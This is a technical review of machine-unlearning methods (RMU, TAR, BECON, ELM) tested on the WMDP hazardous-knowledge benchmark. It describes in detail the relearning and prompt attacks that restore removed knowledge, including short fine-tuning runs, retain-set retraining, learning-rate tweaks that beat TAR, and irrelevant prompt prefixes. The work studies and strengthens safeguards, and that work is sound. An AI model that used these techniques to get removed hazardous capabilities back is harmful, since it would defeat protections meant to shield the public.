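# Unlearning methods after RMU on the WMDP benchmark, and how they hold up against relearning

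## WMDP, RMU and how removal is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The idea began with privacy law, because a person may ask a company to delete their data, and retraining a model from scratch without it is expensive. Safety researchers took it up because large language models learn from text collected across the internet, and some of that text would help a person make a weapon or break into a computer system. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. If the knowledge were removed, no prompt could retrieve it.

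Removing knowledge is hardest with open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and modify. The developer cannot filter requests or withdraw a release, and a user who wants the knowledge back can train the model further, which researchers call a relearning attack.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced the WMDP benchmark and the unlearning method RMU. Much of the research on unlearning hazardous knowledge tests methods on WMDP and compares them with RMU.

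### What WMDP measures

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. The questions are proxies because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself be dangerous. They cover prerequisite knowledge, neighbouring topics or single components of a larger procedure. Li and colleagues asked experts to flag sensitive questions, which they then removed. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question.

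The experts' filtering allowed a small test of whether the public questions are a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge. The experts had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept these as a private test set. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion weights, scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy works for biology, but it only covers multiple-choice questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry questions to assess a new model, notes that they do not test whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could apply its knowledge in a multistep task. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had enough trouble measuring proxy knowledge that they made two revised versions of the biology set.

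The evaluator shows the model a question with its options and takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable, so a model cannot lower its score by declining to answer. Guessing earns 25%. Researchers therefore treat a score near 25% as success, because it means the model's ranking of the options carries almost no information about which one is right. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still gives about 25% as the ideal, provided the model keeps its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, since a thoroughly broken model would also score about 25% on WMDP. In the same paper's experiments, gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text worse, brings the WMDP score close to 25% but also lowers the MMLU score considerably.

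Most of the experiments below start from models with fairly little of the knowledge WMDP tests. Zephyr-7B scores 63.7% on the biology questions (WMDP-Bio) before unlearning, while Llama 4 Maverick, one of the open models tested in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), scores 86.4%.

### How RMU works

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) operates on a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. It needs two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to be removed. Li and colleagues used the research papers that the WMDP-Bio questions were based on for biology, and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. The retain set represents everything that should stay the same, and for this they used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU does not train on the WMDP questions themselves.

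Training starts with a frozen copy of the original model, a chosen layer, and a random vector $u$ of length one that stays fixed throughout. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\|M_{\text{new}}(x) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\,\|M_{\text{new}}(x) - M_{\text{frozen}}(x)\|^2$$

$M(x)$ is the activations at the chosen layer. The first part pushes activations on hazardous text towards $c\,u$, a long vector with no meaning, so that the later layers receive noise. The second part penalises any change from the original activations on ordinary text. The number $c$ sets the target vector's length, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. RMU updates only the chosen layer (layer 7 in Zephyr) and the two before it.

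The first version of the paper calls the method CUT. CUT took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt describing a novice and one describing an expert, and used it to steer the activations for hazardous text in the novice's direction. Further experiments showed that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and that a random vector of the same size did just as well. The later version of the paper therefore simplified the method and renamed it RMU. This finding slightly weakens the original idea that the model would become a novice, since there is no obvious reason why adding noise to one layer would delete anything.

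RMU did very well by the benchmark's own measure. On Zephyr-7B, it cut the WMDP-Bio score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, and MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of ten, fell from 7.33 to 7.10. SCRUB, the best of three older methods in the comparison, left WMDP-Bio at 43.8% and cut MMLU to 51.2%. RMU's damage was mostly to subjects closely related to the removed material. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and accuracy on computer security dropped from 65.0% to 45.0%. These losses barely change the MMLU average because it covers 57 subjects.

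### Hidden or removed

A low score may mean either that the information has been removed from the weights or that it is still there but something keeps it from reaching the output.

Two early tests by Li and colleagues suggested that unlearning had removed the knowledge. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off a model's activations, on models treated with CUT, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts against a treated model with 34 billion weights. After 2,500 steps the search had produced only gibberish, while it jailbroke the untreated model in fewer than 50. But noise in the activations would make a probe fail even if the knowledge survived elsewhere in the model, and RMU changes weights in only three layers. An appendix to the same paper suggests that the knowledge did survive,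 because further training on the cybersecurity forget set brought an unlearned model's score back. Li and colleagues place this result outside their threat model, since a company that serves a model over the internet can always apply unlearning last, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made the distinction exact. Take a fact nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine training the same model in a world where the answer is the other year, and then unlearning the fact in both worlds. If the unlearning really removed the fact, nothing about the two sets of weights would reveal which world each came from. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning process,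 removal requires

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Anything above zero means that some of the fact is still in there.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, because it would require training many copies in many hypothetical worlds. Researchers instead attack the model and see what removed knowledge they can recover.

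### Three kinds of relearning test

Every relearning test trains the unlearned model a little more and then gives it the WMDP questions again. The conclusion that a recovered score supports depends on the text used in that extra training.

The most direct choice of text for relearning is the forget set itself, but the results are the hardest to interpret because the forget set may contain the answers. A model that had truly lost a fact could learn it again from the text, so a higher score doesn't show that the fact survived unlearning. It does show that an attacker who has the text can restore the capability. Finding out more requires checking how little text the recovery took.

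*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) trained the released RMU version of Zephyr on five samples from the forget set. Its WMDP-Bio score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. The gain amounts to roughly 400 questions. Five abstracts of scientific papers cannot plausibly contain that many answers, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

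The second kind of test avoids such guesswork by training on *other* facts from the same field. Deeb and Roger collected independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then split the facts into a training set, T, of 628 and a held-out set, V, of 157. The attacker trains the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. If unlearning had erased the facts in V, training on T could not bring them back, but if it had only made the model suppress the topic in general, undoing the suppression for T should also undo it for V.

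Many WMDP questions overlap or test the same skill, which made the full set unsuitable for this design. Deeb and Roger filtered its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785, a set they call WMDP-Deduped. They also used a dataset of twentieth-century events and their years, and a version of MMLU that they divided by subject. They tested three methods on these datasets, mainly with Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set), and training on random wrong answers. They counted only runs in which accuracy on the retained material fell by 5% or less.

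In every one of these combinations, the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same training. This ratio somewhat overstates the attack's success, because guessing alone keeps accuracy well above zero. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score about 25%, a ratio of 42%. A ratio of 88% would correspond to a score of about 53%, which would still mean that four fifths of the original model's above-chance accuracy had returned. The released Zephyr version of RMU also regained most of its lost accuracy.

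Deeb and Roger also made a fourth dataset of invented people with random birthdays, taught it to the model by fine-tuning (a further round of training), and then unlearned it. On this dataset, unlike the others, the gradient difference and wrong answers methods held up, with recovery below 35%, while RMU again failed. Facts learned in a late round of training seem easier to erase than facts from the original training, so tests that use invented facts may make a method look more robust than it is.

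A failure to recover V proves much less than a success, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, and unlocking T would then do nothing for V. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by making a model suppress some people's birthdays while still giving others', but retraining still raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays from 35% to 83%. They don't claim that retraining would work against every way of hiding facts.

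The third kind of test trains the model on text that has no bearing on the tested facts. Recovery here is the strongest evidence that the model still had the knowledge, because the text can't have taught it. Łucki and colleagues used WMDP's biology retain set, which consists of general biology papers and excludes the forget-set papers and the hazardous topics. They call this text unrelated, although it comes from the same science. Training on ten samples raised the RMU model's score to 61.6%, and training on a thousand restored its original score. They also trained a version of Zephyr to refuse questions on these subjects, and ten samples raised its score only to 57.0%, so RMU was easier to undo on this test than the refusal training it was meant to improve on.

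They reached the same conclusion without any training. They cancelled particular directions in the RMU model's activations as it ran, which raised its score to 64.7% without changing the weights, so the knowledge must have been in the weights already.

Retraining an unlearned model tends to restore more when the text is closer to what was removed. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed this with a toy model that had memorised lists of names in which one pair, "Anthony Mark", kept recurring. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. Retraining on English text that ended in "Anthony" restored it every time, compared with 20% of the time for women's names and 9% for gibberish. On WMDP, they retrained models on general paragraphs that did not contain the answers, and recovered much of what gradient ascent and similar methods had suppressed. With RMU,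 the multiple-choice score recovered easily, but they could not get the model to complete sentences on the subject properly. A recovered WMDP score therefore shows that information survived in the weights, but not that the model is useful again to someone who wants that information.

Later work has used the same tests and repeated the finding. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest relearning attack on an RMU-treated Llama-3.1-8B recovered 27 percentage points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. The same experiments showed that some models appear to resist relearning only because unlearning has badly damaged them, which can mislead comparisons between methods. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) distinguishes deliberate retraining on the target material from ordinary instruction tuning, which a user might do without meaning to recover anything, and finds that both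 weaken RMU's unlearning.

Li and colleagues had asked for methods that would prevent relearning, and the 2024 results showed that unlearning methods were still far from doing so. The later methods start from different ideas of what went wrong. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates relearning attacks during training, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to write about the subject as a novice would instead of using RMU's noise, and Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) limits what the unlearning update can change.

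## Training against simulated tampering: TAR and its successors

RMU's loss is computed on the model as released, without accounting for later changes to the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates such changes during training. TAR repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective.

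TAR is designed to resist an attacker who can change the weights freely but has a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning (each step is one update to the weights). Its threat model excludes jailbreak prompts. It also excludes attackers who could afford a significant fraction of the original training cost, since such attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

### How TAR works

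TAR first installs an ordinary, fragile safeguard called Random Mapping. This gives each token (a word or piece of a word) its own random vector and trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text line up with these vectors at every layer. RMU uses a single random vector instead. Normal next-token training on the retain set limits the damage to the model's other abilities. Random Mapping alone does about as well as RMU. It lowers the WMDP-Bio score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raise it back to 61.6% on average.

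The main phase then runs for 750 rounds. Each round goes like this:

1. TAR copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps. For biology there are six simulated attackers, which differ in their learning rate and their data. Some train on hazardous text throughout, and others start on harmless text and switch.
2. At intervals along those 64 steps, TAR measures how the copy does on hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not trained on.
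3. TAR works out which change to the weights would have made the copy do worse, and applies that change to the original model, together with a correction that protects ordinary behaviour. It then throws the copy away.

Written as an objective, this is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\,D_{\text{TR}})\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\,D_{\text{retain}}).$$

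Here $\theta$ denotes the original model's weights, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ denotes the weights after a simulated attack. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked copy fails on the held-out hazardous text $D_{\text{TR}}$. The retain loss is the usual next-token loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's activations and its activations before this phase. The two $\lambda$s weight these losses, and for biology Tamirisa and colleagues gave the tamper-resistance loss four times the weight of the retain loss.

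The difficulty is in the third step. Minimising this objective exactly requires knowing how a small change to the original weights would alter the outcome of 64 steps of training. If $\delta(\theta)$ is the total change that the attack makes, so that the attacked weights are $\theta' = \theta + \delta(\theta)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta') = \Big(I + \frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta').$$

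The matrix $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ has eight billion rows and eight billion columns, one for each of the model's weights. TAR treats it as zero, so it uses the gradient at the attacked weights as the gradient for the original weights. This shortcut comes from a first-order version of meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. TAR instead looks for starting weights from which the model learns one subject badly. The approximation is crude because it ignores how the starting weights change the path of the attacker's training, and its justification is experimental.

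### Why entropy worked better than the attacker's loss

The obvious choice for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, works poorly. Fine-tuning lowers cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the real next token a low probability, so the defender could train the original model to keep cross-entropy high after the attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps, then fell quickly and stayed low, so the method didn't stop an attacker who kept fine-tuning. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so maximising it can make training diverge.

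Tamirisa and colleagues maximised entropy instead of cross-entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it peaks when every token is equally likely. For Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the peak is $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$. A model at the peak also has a cross-entropy of 11.76, whatever the next token turns out to be. By the end of TAR's training, entropy stayed high throughout the simulated attack. Their stated aim is to flatten the attacker's loss at a high value. Their argument for entropy rests mainly on these loss curves, since a high cross-entropy at every step would serve the defender equally well if training could achieve it.

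The effect lasted well beyond the 64 attack steps simulated in TAR's training. In one test attack on the biology model, the attacker's loss stayed at or above 7 for all 1,000 steps. The same attack broke a model treated with LLMU, an older unlearning method, in fewer than 20 steps. Simulating longer attacks during training also made the plateau last longer, so a developer can gain some resistance by using more computing power.

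### The reported results

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting model against 26 attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacks varied the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), the learning rate and the batch size. Most changed all the weights, but a few used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Each attack ran three times with different random seeds, for 500 steps per run. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its MMLU scores cover only subjects unrelated to the removed material.

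| Field | Model | MMLU | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No unlearning | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | No unlearning | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | No unlearning | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
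| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

By this measure, TAR did far better than the other methods. LLMU, the next best in biology, averaged 61.3% after attack. The chemistry and cybersecurity results are close to chance, but the original model had much less knowledge in those fields, so an attacker had less to recover.

TAR lowered MMLU scores by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 1.5 or less for RMU. A lower tamper-resistance weight reduces this loss but weakens the protection. With the weight in biology cut from 4 to 1, MMLU was 62.5% and average post-attack accuracy was 39.9%.

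When TAR resists an attack, the attacked model also does badly on the retained subjects, so the attacker ends up with a generally damaged model. In a version trained without Random Mapping, the WMDP-Bio score was 47.3% before the attacks and averaged 35.5% after them. Further training on biology had made that model worse at biology, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the knowledge had already gone. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the damage acceptable because they see keeping the model useful as the attacker's responsibility. They add that an honest user could cause the same damage by accident if some of the forbidden material got into their training data. Fine-tuning on economics caused no such problem. It raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, and on WMDP-Bio only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

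The results also depend on which attacks are simulated in TAR's training. Earlier versions of the method failed against an attack that trains on harmless text and hazardous text in sequence. Once a 64-step version of this attack was added to the simulations, accuracy after the full-length attack dropped from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks dropped from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. I would expect the same of most adversarial training, and it is little reassurance against attacks that nobody has thought to include.

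### What repeated attacks found

An average over 26 attacks gives the expected result of a randomly chosen attack, but an attacker can try several and keep the best result. Suppose 22 of the attacks left a model at 30% and the other four restored it to 65%. The average would be about 35%, but anyone who found one of those four could still restore the model to 65%.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, looked for such worst cases in TAR and in RepNoise, a defence that turns a model's activations on harmful requests into noise. They reran three of the original 1,000-step attacks on TAR's biology model five times each with the TAR team's own code, changing only the random seed and therefore the order of the training text. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about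 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, but the best of the five runs passed 60% for all three attacks, not far below the original model's score.

Tamirisa and colleagues later traced part of the discrepancy to a software library that had overridden the random seeds they set. As a result, their test attacks presented the text in orders already used in TAR's training.

Qi and colleagues made the attack succeed consistently with two ordinary changes to the training setup. They replaced the TAR team's training code with a widely used standard version and changed how the learning rate varied over the run. They also found a likely reason the original attacks had often failed: the first few updates to a TAR model have enormous gradients, which seem to wreck the weights before any relearning can happen. The new learning-rate schedule largely avoided this, and the attacker's loss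 then fell smoothly towards zero. Much of TAR's protection therefore came from making the start of training unstable.

Retraining on the biology *retain* set also restored most of the WMDP-Bio score, as Łucki and colleagues had found with RMU, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

The damage to the model was also larger than was apparent from MMLU. Qi and colleagues found that MMLU fell from 65.7% to 55.0%, in line with the original paper, but GSM8K (school mathematics) fell from 74.4% to 4.8% and HumanEval (programming) from 54.7% to 21.1%. The model often produced nonsense when it had to write out an answer, which a multiple-choice test can easily miss. It also gave garbled replies to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?". It complied more often with harmful requests in general, and on one of two tests the rate rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

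### The corrected model and the narrower claim

Most of these figures come from the second version of the TAR biology model, which Tamirisa and colleagues released after finding a mistake in the first. Their retain data had contained much of the material that the model was meant to lose, so part of the training objective was preserving the knowledge they were trying to suppress. The first version's score rose above 45% with no retraining when Qi and colleagues put the WMDP questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read the answers from the full replies. The second version no longer had this weakness, but its answers to harmless biology questions were considerably more garbled than the first version's.

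According to Qi and colleagues, the first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The later version claims resistance to hundreds of steps. In it, Tamirisa and colleagues confirm that results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the text, and report that the plateau holds consistently for 500 steps across several orders. The correction is fair, but the remaining result is narrow because an attacker can train for longer.

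The TAR paper also reports a serious weakness. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning often works against TAR, which the paper describes as a limitation that future work could probably fix. Qi and colleagues reproduced this result and argue that it is a security failure if the threat model includes such attackers. Their argument is stronger, because parameter-efficient fine-tuning is common and takes little compute, and the original tests included it. The TAR paper accepts that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and recommends it as a supplement to other measures.

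### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Simulating whole attacks is expensive, and TAR's training needed eight data-centre GPUs for a model of modest size. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used a simpler stand-in for the attacker: the worst small change that anyone could make to the weights. Their approach builds on sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Applied to unlearning, the basic form is

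$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The forget loss is low when the model has unlearned the material. The inner maximization finds the weight change $\delta$, no larger than $\rho$, that most undoes the unlearning, and the outer minimization trains the model to withstand it. SAM approximates this worst change with a single step of length $\rho$ along the gradient, which takes far less computation than 64 steps of fine-tuning. The resulting weights lie in a flat region of the loss surface, where small changes restore little of the knowledge.

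Fan and colleagues found that SAM and other ways of smoothing the loss consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and books. Smoothing also helped against jailbreak prompts, which TAR does not address. However, smoothing prepares the model only for weight changes within the radius $\rho$, and an attacker who trains for long enough will move the weights further than that.

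### BECON

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents BECON, a method that shapes the loss surface more directly. It aims to slow an attacker's training by controlling both the slope and the curvature of that surface.

Curvature matters because it limits the size of a useful training step. Let $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ be the curvature in the most and least curved directions. Steps that are too large for the most curved direction overshoot, while steps that suit it make little progress in the least curved one. The ratio $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, known as the condition number, sets a standard bound on the distance from the best weights $\theta^*$ after $t$ steps:

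$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2 \le \Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t}\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2.$$

The right-hand side almost vanishes within 100 steps when $\kappa = 10$, but shrinks by only about 40% in 500 steps when $\kappa = 1{,}000$. Earlier work had therefore tried to protect models by raising the condition number. But the formula is an upper bound, so a large $\kappa$ allows training to be slow but does not guarantee it. Nguyen and colleagues also derive a lower bound, which shows that an attacker can still make fast progress if the gradients on harmful data are large.

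BECON therefore adds a plateau term, which penalises how much the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_H$ would fall after one small step in the attacker's direction. With $g$ for the gradient of the harmful loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_H\!\Big(\theta-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big)\approx\rho\,\|g\|,$$

so reducing this term flattens the slope where the attacker starts. Computing the curvature of a model with billions of weights is impractical, and BECON estimates it by splitting each batch of harmful text into small groups and comparing the sizes of their gradients. The theory assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which a language model does not have, so it motivates the method without guaranteeing that it works.

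For WMDP, Nguyen and colleagues added these terms to negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model to treat the forget-set text as a bad answer. They tested Zephyr-7B on the biology questions and averaged over three seeds. After three passes through the relearning data, WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone and stayed at 26% with BECON. After relearning on 60 samples from the forget set, it reached 63% with NPO alone, about the level of the original model, and 36% with BECON. This is a large improvement, but against a small attack, since 500 steps of the kind used against TAR can involve some 32,000 samples. Nguyen and colleagues do not compare BECON with SAM on WMDP, and the two papers' NPO baselines differ, so the results do not show which method works better.

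Nguyen and colleagues did try longer attacks in a related setting, where the attacker trains Llama-2-7B to comply with harmful requests. The BECON model gave harmful answers to 1% of test prompts after five passes through the harmful data and 27% after 20. After 100 passes, the rate was 53% for BECON, 55% for TAR and 56% for RepNoise. Results again varied with the random seed. RepNoise seemed to beat BECON at 20 passes, with 16% harmful answers, but two more runs of the same attack gave 44% and 37%. BECON was much steadier across seeds, but the paper concludes that it slows harmful fine-tuning and does not prevent it.

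## ELM, and the methods compared under the same attacks

TAR and its successors try to control how a model would respond to further training. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) instead aims to make the unlearned model write about a hazardous subject as a novice would. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, partly because RMU doesn't specify what the model should write instead, and an RMU model may answer a question on the removed subject with gibberish.

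### How ELM works

ELM takes its target from the original model. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the text so far. For each passage in the forget set, ELM computes these probabilities three times: for the passage alone, after a prefix that presents it as an expert's work, and after a prefix that presents it as a novice's. It then combines them:

$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P_\theta(x_t \mid c_{\text{novice}},\,x_{<t})}{P_\theta(x_t \mid c_{\text{expert}},\,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

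Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, the two $c$'s are the prefixes, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. The sign $\propto$ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

Suppose the passage is about baking, and the next word can only be "hydration" or "water". The original model gives each a probability of 0.5. After the expert prefix the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and after the novice prefix they are 0.1 and 0.9. With $\eta = 1$, "hydration" gets $0.5 \times 0.1/0.6 \approx 0.083$ and "water" gets $0.5 \times 0.9/0.4 = 1.125$. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become about 0.07 and 0.93.

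By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the formula is proportional to the odds that a novice rather than an expert wrote the text. The original model therefore acts as its own classifier of expert writing, and ELM lowers the probability of text that the model would classify as expert.

In the example, "water" ends up slightly more likely than it was for the novice. Gandikota and colleagues used a much larger power, $\eta = 500$, at which a token whose novice-to-expert ratio is just 1% higher than another's gains a factor of about 145 over it. The target then puts almost all its probability on the token with the highest novice-to-expert ratio, which is not how novices write. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting text is sometimes incoherent and suggest that the rescaling may be too aggressive.

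Training adjusts the new model's probabilities $P_{\theta^*}$ to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} &= \mathbb{E}_{X \in \text{forget}}\;\mathrm{CE}\big(P_{\theta^*}(X),\,P_{\text{target}}(X)\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} &= \mathbb{E}_{X \in \text{retain}}\;\mathrm{CE}\big(P_{\theta^*}(X),\,P_{\theta}(X)\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}} &= \mathbb{E}_{X_p \in \text{forget}}\;\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathrm{CE}\big(P_{\theta^*}(x_t \mid X_p, x_{1:t-1}),\,P_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid X_p, x_{1:t-1})\big)
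\end{aligned}$$

CE is cross-entropy, which here measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The erase loss pulls the model towards the novice target on hazardous text, and the retain loss holds it to its original behaviour on other text. The fluency loss is for smaller models, which otherwise produce gibberish on the removed subject. Models with 32 and 70 billion weights stayed fluent without it. This part of ELM is close to refusal training. It takes a prompt $X_p$ from the forget set, adds a stock sentence proposing a change of subject, generates a continuation of $T$ tokens from the rescaled probabilities, and trains the model on that continuation.

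ELM freezes the original weights and trains low-rank adapters, small matrices whose output is added to that of the existing layers. In Zephyr-7B the adapters are in layers 4 to 7, because earlier research had traced factual recall to the early and middle layers. Training all the weights in those layers brought WMDP-Bio down to 25.4%, compared with 29.7% for the adapters, but it also cut MMLU from 58.5% to 45.2%. The adapters lowered MMLU much less, but they only add a small correction to weights that still hold everything the model learned, so there is some reason to doubt that the knowledge is gone.

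### ELM's results against RMU

Gandikota and colleagues measured fluency by asking each model WMDP questions without the answer options and computing the perplexity of its replies, which measures how poorly a second model predicts them. Lower perplexity is better. The other columns are percentages, except MT-Bench, which is scored out of ten.

| Model | Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench | Perplexity |
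|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.7 | 7.4 |

On Zephyr, the methods score about the same on every test except fluency, where ELM is clearly better. On Llama, ELM seems much better at unlearning, but RMU appears to have been poorly tuned, because Tamirisa and colleagues had used it to bring the same model down to 31.2% with little loss of other knowledge. The fluency result is reversed on Llama, where the RMU model's replies have a lower perplexity than the original model's. Low perplexity means that text is predictable, and repetitive text is predictable too, so I would not give much weight to either fluency result.

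The novice target contributes to ELM's unlearning. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced it with random values in the erase loss, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell only to 57.9%. By contrast, in RMU's predecessor CUT, a random vector worked as well as the novice direction.

ELM also did well in most of its developers' attacks. An automated search for jailbreak prompts found none that worked on ELM in over 5,000 steps, but it succeeded on the original models within 200. A second, faster search also failed, and linear probes did little better than chance. Fine-tuning on the forget set raised ELM's WMDP-Bio score from 29.7% to 42.2% and its cybersecurity score from 27.2% to 29.4%. Gandikota and colleagues concluded that retraining can bring the knowledge back, but with difficulty.

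### Recovery by prompt alone

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) had more success with a much simpler attack in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They reworded the WMDP-Bio questions in several ways, such as translating them, turning them into conversations or putting irrelevant text before them. One kind of irrelevant text raised the accuracy of the ELM version of Zephyr from around 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. ELM versions of Mistral and Llama 3 also recovered some accuracy.

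The knowledge was therefore still in the weights. Jang and colleagues also trained probes on the activations. The probes failed on the ordinary questions but could recover the right answers when this text was in the prompt. So the near-chance probe results in the ELM paper showed only that the knowledge was inactive under ordinary prompts.

None of the other seven methods in the study showed a comparable rise. Jang and colleagues say RMU and TAR achieve robust removal, but that claim is too strong, because Łucki and colleagues had restored most of an RMU model's score with five passages of text. RMU also did better than its overall score suggests when it answered in the required form, a bare letter from A to D. Only 40% of its replies were in that form, but about 40% of those were correct.

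### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Each new method's developers choose their own attacks, which makes their results hard to compare. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran the same 11 attacks on the resulting models. Five attacks change only the prompt. The other six tamper with the model: two alter its internal activations, one deletes some of its weights, and three fine-tune it. Gandikota, who helped develop ELM, co-wrote the paper, so ELM is unlikely to have been badly configured.

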